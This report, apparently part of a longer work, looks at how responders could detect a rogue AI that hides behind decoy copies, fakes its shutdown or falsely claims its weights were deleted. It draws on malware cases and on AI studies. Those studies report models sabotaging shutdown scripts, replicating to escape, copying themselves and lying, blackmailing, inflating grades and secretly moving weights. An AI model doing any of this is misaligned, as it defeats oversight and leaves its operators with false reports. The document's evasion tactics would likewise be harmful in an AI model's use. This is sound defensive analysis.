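Suppose responders are 57% sure after an easy capture that they have the only copy. They then run a test that catches 80% of decoys and wrongly flags 10% of lone copies. They should now be 86% sure if the test raises no alarm, but only 14% sure if it does.

Pawlick and colleagues found that detectors with a high true-positive rate encourage more honest messages than detectors with a low false-positive rate. Tired responders may instead want to tune their test to avoid false alarms, since each one makes more work for them. In the paper's numerical examples, the receiver did best with a detector that had equal rates of false alarms and missed lies. Pawlick and colleagues were surprised to find that an accurate detector sometimes benefits the deceiver too. The receiver always gains from a more accurate detector in their model, so this finding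 doesn't give responders a reason to avoid better tests.

The model has only two types, two messages and one round. Real responders can test again, wait, or search somewhere else, and they usually don't know the error rates of their tests.

### XLoader: one real server among 63 decoys

Criminals have used decoys to protect XLoader, a program that steals data from infected computers. XLoader's developers rent it out by subscription and run the control servers that receive the data and send back commands. Every sample carries a list of 64 internet domains, plus one address stored separately. In earlier versions of XLoader's predecessor, Formbook, the separate address was the real server and all 64 domains were decoys.

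Analysts assumed that XLoader worked in the same way. Bukhteyev and Ladutska (2021), in *Stealth is never enough, or Revealing Formbook successor's C&C infrastructure*, reported that the real server was instead one of the 64 domains. The other 63 were decoys, and so was the address that analysts had trusted. That address worked as a decoy because it matched what analysts had learned from the previous version.

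The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, became suspicious after collecting hundreds of samples. Most domains appeared only once, but a few recurred, and every sample they studied contained exactly one of these. The recurring domains were all less than a year old and shared a registrar and a hosting company. The program also waited to contact its real server until after a short automated test would have ended, but about ten minutes of observation was enough to identify the server. To confirm this, the researchers found the login page of a control panel on one of the suspected servers.

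About a month after they published, a new version appeared with a less predictable pattern of contacts. In a 2022 follow-up, Bukhteyev and Ladutska reported that they had examined more than 100,000 domains and found only 120 real servers. Reuse again exposed these servers, since several domains often shared one address and many showed the same imitation of a hosting company's placeholder page. As of late 2025, version 8.0 still hid its real servers among dozens of decoys, but generative AI had cut parts of the analysis from days to hours, according to *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025).

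The decoys cost XLoader's developers almost nothing, because most were other people's legitimate websites. The real servers took money and effort to set up, so the developers reused them, and comparing enough samples revealed the repetition. A rogue AI's principal copies might have a similar weakness if they shared scarce things such as payment accounts or stolen machines. The comparison is limited, since XLoader's decoys were only addresses and people designed the scheme. Decoys can also harm bystanders. Bukhteyev and Ladutska warned that security vendors might mistake the legitimate sites for malicious ones, and responders hunting a rogue AI could similarly shut down an innocent customer's model.

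### Telling a decoy from a principal copy

Responders who have caught a copy need to know whether it could have done everything they are investigating, and they can start by testing its capability. If the intruder broke into a well-defended system and the captured copy cannot solve a much easier exercise, something more capable was probably involved. However, the copy might be underperforming on purpose. *Threat Matrix* reports that researchers have produced this behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning models, but that there is limited evidence of it arising spontaneously outside controlled settings. It also cautions that many of the evaluations behind its ratings are a year or more old. A capability test also cannot expose a decoy with the same weights as the principal copy, because the two are equally capable.

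The bills are harder to fake. Suppose stolen payment accounts show $5,000 a day spent on accelerators, and the captured copy uses thirteen accelerators, which cost $624 a day in total. The remaining money would pay for seven more copies, so the responders should keep looking until they know where it went. The same accounting works for electricity and network traffic. This method fails if the principal copy is stored but not running, or if it runs on hacked machines whose owners pay the bills.

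A caught copy's messages may lead responders to other copies, and a lack of messages may be suspicious if the intruder's work clearly needed coordination. An isolated copy is not necessarily a decoy, though, because an AI might keep its copies apart so that one capture does not expose the others. Responders can also compare both sides of a connection, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026, and check whether the copy's supposed contacts ever replied.

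A copy's start time is mainly useful for ruling it out of earlier events. A copy that started on Tuesday cannot have carried out a break-in on Monday. One that started just after responders revoked the first credentials is suspicious, but newer copies are not always the decoys. With XLoader, the real servers were the recently registered ones. Start times also come from logs, so this test is only as reliable as those logs.

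The most direct test is to stop the captured copy and see whether activity elsewhere stops. If a stolen account is still in use, there is either another copy or another intruder. This only works if somebody is watching the other places, which Hugging Face could not do when it cleaned up its own machines in July. Silence is weaker evidence than continued activity, because the remaining copies could be waiting. But waiting delays whatever the AI is trying to do, so this test is harder for it to pass than one that a copied file or a false note would satisfy.

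When a copy passes all five tests, the results may not be independent. Every test except the capability test may depend on the same cloud provider's records, so one gap or error there could affect all of those results. Responders learn more from checking a different source, such as a bank or another victim, than from repeating a test on the same logs.

### What a captured copy gives away

An obvious objection to using decoys is that every captured copy gives responders evidence. They learn the model's size from its weights, and therefore what hardware to look for. They can run the copy in isolation and watch where it looks for machines and money. They can also use its keys to identify accounts to close and its contacts to decide where to search next. Losing several decoys could be worse for the AI than losing one, since responders could compare them, as Bukhteyev and Ladutska compared samples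 of XLoader.

How much the AI loses when a copy is captured depends on what the responders already have. If the rogue AI is a stolen copy of a developer's model, the developer already has the weights, so a captured copy mainly adds its notes, keys and contacts. If the AI has been retraining itself, or someone else has modified it, the captured weights could give responders their first chance to study the model they are looking for. A decoy built on a different, smaller model would avoid giving away the rogue AI's own weights but would be easier to recognise as a decoy. Responders should also be cautious about what they learn from a captured copy about the others, since an AI that planned the capture could have given it false information.

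Because of these drawbacks, deliberate decoys seem most plausible when responders are in a hurry or already know the model well. Responders may also be misled without any plan, if they catch the busiest copy first and conclude that they are finished while a quieter one survives by luck. Ånestrand (2025) imagines about 100,000 rogue copies with different goals, in a fictional timeline that branches off the earlier scenario *AI 2027*. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they go after the most harmful first. Conspicuous copies would then draw attention away from the others, whether or not anything had arranged it, and would distort any estimate of the total based on which copies are easy to catch.

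### Would a copy accept being caught?

Some evidence suggests that AI agents will accept a loss for a group, since some of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 risked their own runs to help others with their scores. But *Threat Matrix* notes that models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests, which suggests that they might resist instead. Researchers had not yet evaluated such sabotage against layered defences with active human responders. Neither finding shows what a copy would do if another copy asked it to let responders catch it.

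The argument that a decoy copy would agree to be caught is conjecture. Ending one running process may do little harm to an AI's goal if that goal concerns something outside the AI and other copies with the same weights will keep pursuing it. A copy that valued its own continuation would have reason to refuse, and so might one that had come to disagree with the others while working separately. Copies with identical weights can make different decisions because each has its own notes and history.

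A decoy doesn't have to agree to be caught, however. Another copy could start it somewhere responders are likely to search and tell it nothing about the plan. The decoy would then try to hide or keep working like any other copy, and questioning it would not reveal the plan. So even if tests showed that copies refuse to be sacrificed, responders could not rule out that the copy they caught was a decoy.

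## Feigned shutdown: appearing to stop while continuing elsewhere

In a feigned shutdown, a rogue AI appears to have stopped but is still running, or can be restarted, somewhere else. There is no documented case of an AI system doing this to responders, but in tests AI models have ignored requests to stop, started new instances of their own service and secretly saved another model's weights. Human intruders have made tens of thousands of infected machines look clean.

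### Four meanings of "it has stopped"

When a responder reports that the AI has stopped, they could mean any of four things. Each needs its own evidence, and the first three can be true while the AI survives.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The process ended | Process records and power use, measured from outside the machine | Another copy is running, or this one will restart |
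| The network went quiet | Traffic logs from equipment the AI could not alter | The AI has paused, or uses a connection nobody is watching |
| Its access no longer works | Login records, and refused attempts in other systems' logs | The AI is still running, or has other credentials |
| No usable copy of the weights remains | No single observation | A stored copy is on a disk nobody has searched |

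If the AI had administrator access, a machine's own list of processes is weak evidence that it has stopped, because it could have changed what the list shows. Even a process that really has ended may come back, since cluster software normally restarts failed programs automatically. A responder who kills a process should check again a few minutes later.

A program can also keep running after it loses access, like the OpenAI agent that decided to wait when Hugging Face locked it out.

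The law does not settle which meaning applies. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act does not define a safe state or specify how to handle a system that evades the stop. He warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave it active elsewhere, because many parties share control of it. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

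Responders will often have to rely on seeing no activity, which could mean that the system is gone or only dormant. Suppose they are 70% sure that they have ended the last copy, and that a surviving copy would have a 5% chance each day of doing something they would notice. The chance of a surviving copy going unnoticed for 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. If the responders notice nothing in that time, they can be 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.21), or about 92%, sure that no copy is left.

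But a stored copy, or a program waiting for a set date, would certainly stay silent for the whole month. If the responders' 30% doubt is entirely about copies like these, a month of silence leaves them still only 70% confident that the AI is gone. If half the doubt is about active copies and half is about dormant ones, their confidence reaches 79% after a month and can never exceed 82% (0.7 ÷ 0.85), however long they wait. These numbers are illustrative, but the limit is real because waiting can only rule out copies that would have acted by now.

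### The Cisco infections that disappeared from scans

In October 2023, intruders used a previously unknown flaw in IOS XE, the software on many of Cisco's routers and switches, to take over tens of thousands of devices. They created administrator accounts and installed an implant, a small program that ran commands sent over the web. Cisco disclosed the attack on 16 October. Researchers could count infected devices from outside because the implant responded to a certain web request with an identifying string of characters.

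Scans found as many as 60,000 infected Cisco devices. On 21 October, the count fell to between 100 and 1,200, depending on who was scanning. It seemed unlikely that so many owners had cleaned their devices at once, and Cisco did not release its first fixes until the 22nd. One theory was that a vigilante was restarting the devices to remove the implant, which did not survive a restart.

The Dutch security company Fox-IT found the explanation by examining network traffic to an infected device. The intruders had replaced the implant with a version that answered only requests that carried a particular authorisation value. The scanners did not send this value, so they got no answer. Fox-IT then checked for infection by requesting a malformed web address, because infected devices returned a different error page from clean ones. On 23 October, the company reported that 37,890 devices were still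 infected.

The earlier scans had counted responses from the implant, and the intruders controlled those responses. The error page was a side effect they had apparently overlooked. The difference between 60,000 and 37,890 does not show how many devices had been cleaned, because the two figures come from different methods.

Restarting a device removed the malicious implant but left the intruders' administrator accounts in place, so an owner could have correctly confirmed that the implant was gone even though the intruders could still log in.

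A rogue AI could appear to have shut down by changing what its copies send in reply to a scan, though no AI system is known to have done this. Publishing a detection method helps other owners check their machines, but it also shows the intruder what to change. It would be sensible for responders to keep a second, independent detection method unpublished, and to investigate any sudden fall in the number of copies detected before concluding that the copies are gone.

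### Models that refused to stop

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. A model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that requesting the next one will run a script that shuts it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in the May 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered with the script in 7 of 100.

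Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the test to thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nothing told them to comply. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction put shutdown ahead of the current task, and 2% when it put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Chin reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions, but Thorstad's account seems more dependable because it reports each wording separately.

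The basic test gives the model conflicting orders, because it has a task to finish and isn't told whether the shutdown matters more. To address this, Palisade tested the clearer wordings. Most of the resistance disappeared, so much of it probably came from the conflict, but Grok 4 kept resisting even when the instructions said which order took priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, gave three leading models the strengthened instructions and also told them how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance, as did telling the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing this. Chin, however, reports that Palisade's models did resist more when they learned that they would never be run again, and nobody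 has reconciled these results.

Thorstad also objects that there was only one task, that it was harmless, and that the problem lay largely with one model. The last point is fair for the tests with clear instructions, but three models resisted in most runs of the basic version, and real operators don't always give clear instructions. Palisade suggests that the behaviour comes from training on maths and coding, which rewards models for getting around obstacles.

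None of this was feigned shutdown, because the models kept answering maths problems in the same place and anyone could see from the output that they had not stopped.

The newest results are in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models, 63,000 times in all. In the main experiment, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In a smaller one, the request was plain text that the model could not verify. The researchers also hid stop requests that a model should not obey in files and query results that the agent read during its work.

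The table gives the results for one of the task collections, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
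| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 almost never obeyed a hidden request but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones it could not verify. When it could check the signature, it stopped every time. This suggests that some apparent resistance is caution about who is asking. Caution doesn't explain all of it, because some agents verified the request and carried on anyway. In the tests built from real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after a successful check. The agents there most often said that the task came first or that the request seemed suspicious.

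Without signatures, agents failed to stop in 502 responses. In 385 of these (77%), the agent continued its task without any sign that it was refusing. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed these cases.

An operator who accepted the word "terminate" as proof of shutdown could believe that an agent had stopped when it was still running. Biyani and colleagues counted this reply as a stop, but they point out that it does not establish that the process shut down for good. An agent would have got a perfect score if it had given the right reply after arranging for another copy to continue, or if it had manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The low rates in the table are useful as a measure of whether models agree to stop, but they are not evidence against feigned shutdown.

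### Starting again somewhere else

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested what agents do when an automated process keeps shutting down their service to free up resources. Each agent ran as part of a service on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. The service belonged to a "deployment", a group of identical instances, and the process kept reducing their number. The agent could add instances to the same deployment, which would help only briefly, or create a separate deployment that the process would leave alone. The researchers called the second option an escape.

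They ran ten trials on each of 21 models, using a prompt that did not mention copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives results from the same scenario, and the table includes one model from that report.

| Model | Started new instances | Escaped | Started more than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
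| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two publications share several authors and nearly all their figures, so they are effectively one experiment. They differ on which of two Qwen3-32b results belongs to which setting of the model. An earlier edition of the report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), did not include this scenario. It put most models in its lowest risk category for self-replication and some reasoning models in the middle one.

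The main weakness is the prompt, which told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available and that it had to take appropriate measures if the number of instances fell. An agent that created a new deployment was therefore following instructions. Zhang and colleagues reply that they record escape as a behaviour, without ignoring it or endorsing it as safe, and judge the risk by how many unnecessary instances the agent started. This is a better measure, but the prompt did not state a limit, so starting too many may show poor judgement rather than an attempt to survive.

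In a related test, Zhang and colleagues forbade agents to use cluster resources and then added a threat to shut them down if they failed. o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials without the threat and 30% with it. The researchers describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but with ten trials, the increase is a single trial.

It is also unclear how much copying took place. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication to include copying the weights, but they accessed the proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-4o through their developers' online services. The weights stayed with the developers, so the new instances of these agents can't have contained them.

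The agents did not hide their new deployments, so the experiment shows relocation rather than deception. Still, responders who watched only the original deployment could have seen its instances fall to zero while the service continued under another name, just as they would have if the agent had meant to fool them. A check of the whole cluster would have found the new deployment, which is a good reason to list everything running after a shutdown, including anything that was not running before it.

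### Copying and concealment

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published early evidence from OpenAI's o1 that a model might copy itself and then lie about it. According to Chin, the researchers gave o1 a strong goal and let it find internal messages about its coming replacement. It tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model in about 2% of runs, and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5%. In another test, it secretly changed results to suit its assigned goal in 19% of runs. When the researchers asked o1 what it had done, it denied the action or gave a different explanation in 99% of cases.

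Copying and denial together would amount to a feigned shutdown, because the operators would believe they had replaced the old model and the model would not correct them. But the rates come from different tests, and Chin does not report how often o1 did both in the same run. Prompting o1 with a strong goal also mattered, since attempts to disable oversight fell below 1% when Apollo removed that prompting. Apollo presented its work as a test of whether o1 could scheme, not of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

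Newer models have improved on some tests of this kind. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown. Chin reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that recent Claude models are at or near zero. Anthropic has since found other problems in high-risk tests, including models that altered transcripts or made them misleading.

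In April 2026, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley (Potter et al.) published experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, a behavior the team called "peer-preservation". A model either graded another AI agent, which would be shut down if it scored badly, or managed a server that held the other agent's weights. The model learned from company files or its own stored notes whether the other agent had been a good colleague. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a version in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

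Some models protected another model by inflating its grade or switching off the shutdown setting. Others moved its weights to another server. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graded honestly when they believed humans were monitoring them, but changed the scores or secretly saved the weights when they believed nobody was. A trade-press article, *New Research Reveals AI Models Refuse to Kill Each Other*, describes models that claimed to have finished the task while keeping the other model active.

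These are the closest cases so far to a feigned shutdown, because the operator would believe a model was gone while a usable copy remained. However, the model that hid the copy was not the one facing shutdown, and the environment was staged.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and confirmed that they protect other agents, and do so more after a good working relationship. The size of the effect is less certain. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged setup, it also got figures different from its published ones. This may be because Google changed the model behind its online service, but outsiders can't check.

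Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention preservation and that the model learned about the relationship from documents it read while doing its task. By her account, the researchers did not ask for the behaviour. But they also wrote the documents, so the models could still have been playing along with a story about a loyal colleague in danger.

The replication offers some evidence that the models understood their instructions. When Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, its reasoning almost always mentioned the conflict with its orders and gave a justification. However, another AI model classified this reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those classifications were.

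When the replication replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired, the models protected the human about as much, so the motive does not seem to be loyalty among AIs. This fits one explanation the Berkeley researchers gave Fortune (2026), a general aversion to causing perceived harm to others. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, openly refused to carry out the shutdown on ethical grounds. An open refusal causes responders far less trouble than a false report, because they can give the job to someone else.

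If responders use an AI agent to help with a takedown and tell it to delete a rogue AI's weights, the agent might move them instead and report that it had deleted them. Nobody has tested this in a real response. Responders could catch the simplest form of this deception by checking the server with an ordinary program rather than asking the agent.

### Organisms that played dead

A system can feign a shutdown without any plan to deceive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant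 if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the random ones in the main environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

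The organisms did not know they were being tested, but deleting those that failed was enough to favour those that behaved differently during the test. AI training might have a similar effect if it penalises resistance to shutdown only in recognisable tests. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* gives a small hint of this. It followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rate at which the model moved another agent's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate at which it behaved well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The combined rate changed less, from 9.8% to 7.8%. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one small model and the study did not investigate the cause.

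Biyani and colleagues tried to make their shutdown tests harder to recognise by building some of them from recordings of real developers' work. They asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was at least 0.95 for the standard benchmarks but 0.79 for the tests built from developers' work, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. However, an agent in the middle of a task might notice different clues from a model reading the transcript.

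## False claims of destruction and the limits of proving deletion

When a rogue AI goes quiet, somebody may also tell the responders that it is gone. The AI could claim to have deleted its last copy, or a hacker, company or police force could claim to have captured and destroyed it. A third party could pass on either claim. Nobody has documented an AI system falsely telling responders that it had destroyed itself, although in tests some models have falsely reported shutting down another model that they had kept active. Criminal groups have made similar claims several times, and some were false.

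As in a signalling game, a statement is informative only if a liar would be less likely to make it than someone telling the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that responders are 60% sure that no copy is left. The chance that somebody tells them so is 0.9 if it is true, and 0.8 if a copy has survived and its holder wants the search to end. After hearing the claim, they should be (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 63%, sure. Their confidence will rise only slightly whenever the claim can be made without effort or risk.

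### Deletion that victims paid for

LockBit, a ransomware group, stole organisations' data and promised to delete it if they paid. In February 2024, an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized much of the group's infrastructure and found data from victims who had paid. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down* reports that the group kept such data on file-sharing sites as well as its own servers, and within days was naming new victims on a new site.

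The police finding does not show how often LockBit broke its promise, because the agency referred only to "some of the data". Carelessness may explain some of the failures to delete. Either way, the victims who paid could not check whether their data had been deleted. They could see only that nobody had published it, which would also be true if LockBit had kept a copy for later.

In December 2024, an intruder stole student records from PowerSchool, an education software company, and the company paid a ransom. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the intruder then shared a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. PowerSchool said in January that it believed the data had been deleted without any further copying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*.

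On 7 May 2025, PowerSchool (2025) told customers in a letter that somebody was using the stolen data to extort school districts. Samples matched the data stolen in December, so the company did not think there had been a second break-in. The match shows that a copy survived, but not whether the original intruder kept it or somebody else had already obtained it. The video may have been genuine, since a person can delete one copy on camera and keep another.

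The schools had relied on PowerSchool, which had relied on the intruder's word. According to Cybersecurity Dive, North Carolina's education department complained that the company had assured customers five months earlier that the data was destroyed, which had "proven to be incorrect". Repeating a claim without further evidence does not make it stronger, even if the organisation repeating it is honest. Responders could make the same mistake if they counted an AI's claim, a cloud company's report of it and a news story about that report as three separate sources.

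Extortion groups have a commercial reason to keep their promises, because future victims may refuse to pay a group known for breaking them. A rogue AI that expected to face only one takedown would not have this reason to be honest.

### A seizure that no police force confirmed

The BlackCat group, also known as ALPHV, provided ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. In early March 2024, after the group took a $22 million payment over an attack on the US company Change Healthcare, its website began showing an FBI seizure notice. BlackCat said it was closing and blamed "the feds", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024).

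The FBI had posted a real notice during a raid on BlackCat the previous December. Fabian Wosar, a ransomware researcher at the security company Emsisoft, examined the source code of the new notice and concluded that it was a saved copy of the old one. The Hacker News (2024) reported that he told his followers police would have no reason to use a saved version. The Record reported that the US Department of Justice, Europol and the National Crime Agency denied involvement, while the FBI declined to comment.

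Researchers concluded that BlackCat had staged the seizure to avoid paying its affiliates. One of them, Will Thomas, called it a classic exit scam, in which a group pretends to have been shut down, keeps its partners' money and starts again under a new name (The Star, 2024). He noted that BlackCat was itself believed to be a new name for an earlier group, DarkSide.

A rogue AI, or a person who wanted to keep its weights, could fake a capture in the same way. Responders should contact the supposed captor through a channel they already trust and examine where the announcement came from. These checks worked well against BlackCat, but a more careful forger might not have left traces in the source code. The supposed captor may also not give a clear answer, as when the FBI refused to comment.

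Even a real seizure would have left stolen data in other hands. BlackCat's affiliates said they still had 4 terabytes from Change Healthcare.

### A retirement with excuses prepared

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a group that stole data from dozens of large companies in 2025, announced on 11 September that it was shutting down (ZeroFox, *Prominent Threat Collective Announces Disbandment*, 2025). Its farewell message said that more companies would disclose breaches, but that this would "not mean we are still active" (Security Boulevard, *Threat Group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Says It's Shutting Down*, 2025). It also said that some victims would still receive ransom demands for earlier attacks.

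The message ended with a long list of aliases, including IntelBroker. Hackread's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Hacker Group Announces Shutdown* points out that IntelBroker was arrested in June. The list was therefore poor evidence that everyone on it had agreed to stop.

By 7 October, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) was reporting a broad extortion campaign by ShinyHunters, a group closely linked to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. In *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the retirement "incredibly short-lived", if it was real at all. The extortionists had taken the data earlier in the year, so someone who believed the farewell could still have dismissed the October demands as the leftovers it had predicted.

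A rogue AI's final message could warn that some automatic payments or scheduled programs would continue for a while. The warning might be true, but it would give responders a reason to ignore signs of a surviving copy. Before giving the message any weight, they should write down what would prove it false. A new break-in or a newly rented server would be better evidence of a surviving copy than an old program still running, because a leftover payment or program is less likely to have caused it.

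### Why no message can prove that no copy exists

No message, whether a video, a signed certificate or the result of a calculation, can prove that a file's holder has deleted every copy. A dishonest holder could copy the file to a disk and unplug the disk. They could then do exactly what an honest holder would do with the remaining copy, and send the same message. The recipient could not tell the two cases apart, so a more convincing video would not have solved PowerSchool's problem. In the earlier calculation, the claim would be equally likely whether or not the holder had kept a copy, and the responders would remain 60% sure.

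*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts an encrypted file with a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a safe without the key and he returns it unopened, she knows he can no longer get at its contents. If she sends him an encrypted file, he can return or delete it but keep a copy that he can read once he gets the key.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so responders can't tell from the file how many copies exist. They have to rely on records of access and transfers, if anyone kept them.

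Researchers who work on removing information from AI models face the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that somebody has altered a model to remove the influence of certain data, without revealing the model's weights. But it does not try to prove that the old version is gone, and acknowledges that an archived copy may remain on the device. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which concerns privacy tests for AI models, treats the release of weights as irrevocable even when the developer shares them only with a known partner.

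### What a proof of secure erasure establishes

Responders can sometimes prove a narrower claim, that one particular device no longer holds its old contents. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed a method for small devices such as wireless sensors. A trusted computer, called the verifier, tests the device in four steps:

1. The verifier sends enough fresh random data to fill all the device's writable memory.
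2. The device stores the data, overwriting what was there.
3. The device sends all the data back, and the verifier compares it with the original.
4. If they match, the verifier installs clean software.

The method works because random data cannot be compressed. A device that secretly kept some of its old contents would not have room for all the new data. For every old bit it kept, it would have to guess one bit of the new data, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right.

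For example, a verifier might check a server that has exactly 2 terabytes of writable memory, including a disk that holds a 1-terabyte weights file. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the verifier needs 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, to send 2 terabytes of random data, and the server needs the same time to return it. If the server kept the weights, it would have no room for half of the random data and would have to guess those 8 trillion bits. If it kept only a 16-byte password, it would have to guess 128 bits, and its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

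Perito and Tsudik also found a way for the device to avoid sending all the data back. It returns a message authentication code, a short checksum that depends on a secret key, and the key is the last part of the random data. Because the key arrives last, the device has to keep all the earlier data until then, whereas it could calculate an ordinary checksum as the data arrived, without storing it. In their tests, a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds to receive the data, and calculating the fastest checksum took another 28.

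To save more time, the verifier can check a random selection of memory blocks. In one example, the device has 5,120 blocks, 1% of them hold something other than the random data, and the verifier checks 512. The chance of finding at least one of the altered blocks is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%. (The paper prints 99.94%, which does not match its formula.) But if the intruder needed only one block, the same check would find it less than 10% of the time. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding a large weights file than a stolen key or a small program that could fetch the weights again.

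The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier knows the device's full memory size. A second 1-terabyte disk in the example server could hold the weights throughout the test.
- Nobody has modified the hardware. Perito and Tsudik assume an attack through software alone.
- A small part of the memory is read-only and holds the program that runs the test, so the intruder cannot change it.
- The device gets no outside help during the test.

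The test fails if the server has outside help. The server could forward the random data to another machine, which would store it and send it back when the verifier asked, so the weights could stay where they were. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming a wireless device's other communications, but isolating a server in somebody else's data centre would need the owner's cooperation.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace isolation with a time limit. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier repeatedly asks for small parts of the contents and measures how quickly each answer arrives. A helper far enough away cannot answer in time, so the device has to hold the data itself. They prove that three versions of this method are secure if the helper is too far away, but a second server in the same rack might be close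 enough to answer in time.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers and found them feasible, but none was best in every setting. The protocols that tolerate outside help may guarantee only partial erasure. In one example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed questions, the guarantee covers 90% of the memory, and a cheating device has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

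Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) did the closest work on AI hardware, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They put random data in the memory of a graphics processor, a common type of accelerator, and asked for calculations on that data at unpredictable times. The answers took longer if somebody had moved the data off the chip. But they designed the test to monitor how people use the chips, and they call its measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Their method of recognising hardware identifies only the chip's model, so another chip of the same model could take its place.

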